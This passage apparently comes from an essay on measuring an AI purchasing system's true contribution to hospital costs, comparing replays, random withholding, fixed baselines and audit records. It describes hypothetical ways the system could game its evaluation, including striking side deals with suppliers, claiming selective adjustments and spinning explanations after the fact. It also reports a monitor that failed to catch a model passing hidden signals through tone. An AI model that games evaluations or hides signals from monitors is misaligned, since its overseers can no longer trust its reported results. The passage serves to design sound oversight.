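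Language models made the same mistake. The researchers showed them pairs of positions in which the current score was misleading and asked which would end better. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models they tried, was right 34% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Warning it that scores can mislead raised this only to 38%. A much smaller model trained on replayed outcomes was right 77.5% of the time. In a controlled comparison, a judge trained on replays scored 61%, while one trained on a capable model's opinions about the same pairs scored 39%, so the replays provided information that the model's opinions lacked.

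The researchers also used the replay-trained judge to reward an agent during training. The table compares the judge's rewards with rewards based on the final score and on the current score. The agents trained in stages, and the middle column shows how many points they gained in the stage that began with 80 turns left.

| Reward | Gain in the 80-turn stage | Final score in full games |
|---|---|---|
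| End-of-game score | 5.04 | 23.21 |
| Current score | 0.83 | 23.29 |
| Replay-trained judge | 8.94 | 21.30 |
| Current score early, judge later | not tested | 22.37 |
| End-of-game score early, judge later | not tested | 23.35 |

The judge helped most in the middle of the game, but by the end of training the best mixed reward beat the current score by only 0.06 points. The judge alone produced the lowest final score. This is good evidence that replays can teach a model to value positions more accurately, but weak evidence that they produce better agents.

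Another comparison shows how luck can make a misleading measure look reliable. Between turns 50 and 69, the player with the higher current score went on to do worse in about 4% of pairs with different starting positions, but in 22% of pairs with the same start. A good starting position raises both the current and final scores, so the current score predicts the final one well across different starts even when it is a poor measure of how well someone played. The hospitals would have the same problem if they compared purchasing systems across groups with very different suppliers.

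Replays also became less accurate over longer horizons. The replay estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual final scores in games of 60 turns, but 0.58 in games of 80 turns. The current score's correlation with the final score fell further, from 0.81 to 0.12. Liu and colleagues used eight replays per position and concluded that early positions in long games need more. Computer-controlled players finished most of the replays, so a position that only a skilled player could exploit would look worse than it was.

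### Where the real world allows a replay

In a simulator that the agent can't alter, replays could block all three ways of steering credit. The evaluator can calculate luck, blame and the baseline by changing one decision and running the simulation forward from there. In the real world, this works only where someone can restore the earlier conditions and knows how the surroundings would have responded.

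Software comes closest, because a company can restore last month's code and give the same task to another model or a programmer. The hospitals could do something similar with stock control. They have records of how many gloves each ward used every day, so they could apply the old staff's ordering rule to those records and compare the shortages and storage costs. This works as long as the wards would have used the same number of gloves under either rule.

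Replay doesn't work for negotiations, because nobody knows how a supplier would have answered a different offer, and the purchasing system itself keeps the records that a simulation would need. The closest alternative is to have someone else make some of the negotiating decisions at the same time.

### Withholding the system at random

The finance committee has four institutional measures available:

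| Measure | Main route it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the system at random | Credit for luck | Tested on adverts and coding tools, over much shorter horizons |
| Let an outsider fix the baseline in advance | Shaping the counterfactual | In use for forest credits, proposed for AI systems |
| Require a causal model before the results | Credit for luck and shifted blame | Proposed |
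| Disclose actions and risks | Shifted blame and hidden risks | Partly tested on short records, proposed for long deployments |

Advertisers already withhold ads from randomly chosen people to find out which sales an ad caused. Hospitals could test a purchasing system in the same way. Suppose they buy 400 kinds of product and spend the same amount on each. Before the three years begin, they randomly choose 40 kinds to leave with the old staff and assign the other 360 to the system. A general fall in prices affects both groups, so comparing them keeps the system from getting credit for it.

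If the cost of each product changes for its own reasons by a standard deviation of 15%, the standard error of the estimated saving is

15% × √(1/360 + 1/40) = 2.5%

A saving of 5% would be just detectable. The true saving in the original example, 3 million, was only about 1% and would be too small to detect. Splitting the products evenly between the system and the staff would reduce the standard error to 1.5% but cost the hospitals more. If the system saves 5% of a 285 million bill, leaving half the products with the staff costs the hospitals 7.1 million, compared with 1.4 million for leaving a tenth.

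A small comparison group is also easier to manipulate. Suppose the system saves no money overall, but persuades a supplier to charge 1 million less for the system's products and 1 million more for the staff's. The staff's bill rises from 28.5 million to 29.5 million, or 3.5%. The committee infers that the system's products would also have cost 3.5% more without it, and credits it with saving about 10 million. If the products were split evenly, the same deal would get it credit for 2 million. The committee should therefore check contracts with suppliers that serve both groups.

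The withholding also has to last as long as the effects do. Suppose the committee switches the system on and off in alternate months. In its months the system cuts costs by 1 million by running down stock, and in the following months the staff spend an extra 2 million to replace it. The system's months then appear to cost 3 million less than the staff's, although the system loses the hospitals a net 1 million every two months. In a three-year test, each product would have to stay with the same buyer throughout.

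Random withholding measures an average over many decisions, so it can't show whether the system or the supplier caused one particular shortage, and it can't evaluate a single contract that covers the whole hospital group.

### Fixing the comparison and the explanation in advance

When withholding is impractical, someone with no stake in the result could write down a formula for the baseline before the system starts. The formula might take the previous three years' spending and adjust it for a public price index and the number of patients. It will contain errors, but the system won't be able to choose a different formula once the actual spending is known.

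The formula should also cover exceptional events. Suppose five such events occur during the three years, each equally likely to have raised or lowered costs by 2 million, so that their average total effect is zero. If the system can request an adjustment when an event raised costs and say nothing when one lowered them, it will gain an average of 5 million in undeserved credit. A rule written in advance would apply to both kinds of event. Setting the formula in advance doesn't protect its inputs, so it should not use anything the system controls, such as the system's own forecasts or list prices it has negotiated.

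The committee could also ask the system to commit to a causal explanation in advance. The system claimed that prices had an 80% chance of falling if the buyer opened talks with suppliers and a 20% chance otherwise. On the rival view, the chance was one in three whatever the buyer did. Suppose the system states its odds and then opens talks for five of ten product groups. Prices fall in two of the five groups with talks and two of the five without. If the groups' prices move independently, this result is about ten times as likely on the rival view as on the system's. If the system could explain the result afterwards instead, it could say that talks work only with certain kinds of supplier and cite the two groups with talks where prices fell.

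Such a commitment is useful only if it covers enough separate results to test it. The committee would learn very little from a prediction about one worldwide price fall. There is also no direct evidence that committees would keep to the commitment after hearing a more persuasive explanation, and warnings about an adviser's incentives did not make investors more accurate overall.

### Disclosing actions and risks

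An evaluator who can see what the system did doesn't have to rely on the system's account. To trace a shortage, the committee would want the original orders and delivery notes, with their dates, in a record that the system can't edit. Such a record mainly limits blame-shifting. When language models audited a simulated supply chain, they found the source of a fault far more often from the original documents than from reports that all named the wrong party.

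Disclosure of risks deals with losses that haven't happened yet. The glove reserve cost 3 million a year and prevented an expected loss of 4 million. If the committee charged the system 4 million for each year without the reserve, cutting it would show up as a loss of 1 million before any interruption occurred. But if the committee accepted the system's claim that the chance of an interruption was one in 200, not one in 30, the charge would be only 0.6 million and cutting the reserve would look profitable. An insurer's quote would be a better guide, because the insurer would lose money if it set the odds too low.

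Even a monitor that can read a system's entire output can miss information the system is passing on. In the loan experiment, the average penalty such a monitor gave stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the model was conveying nationality through its tone.
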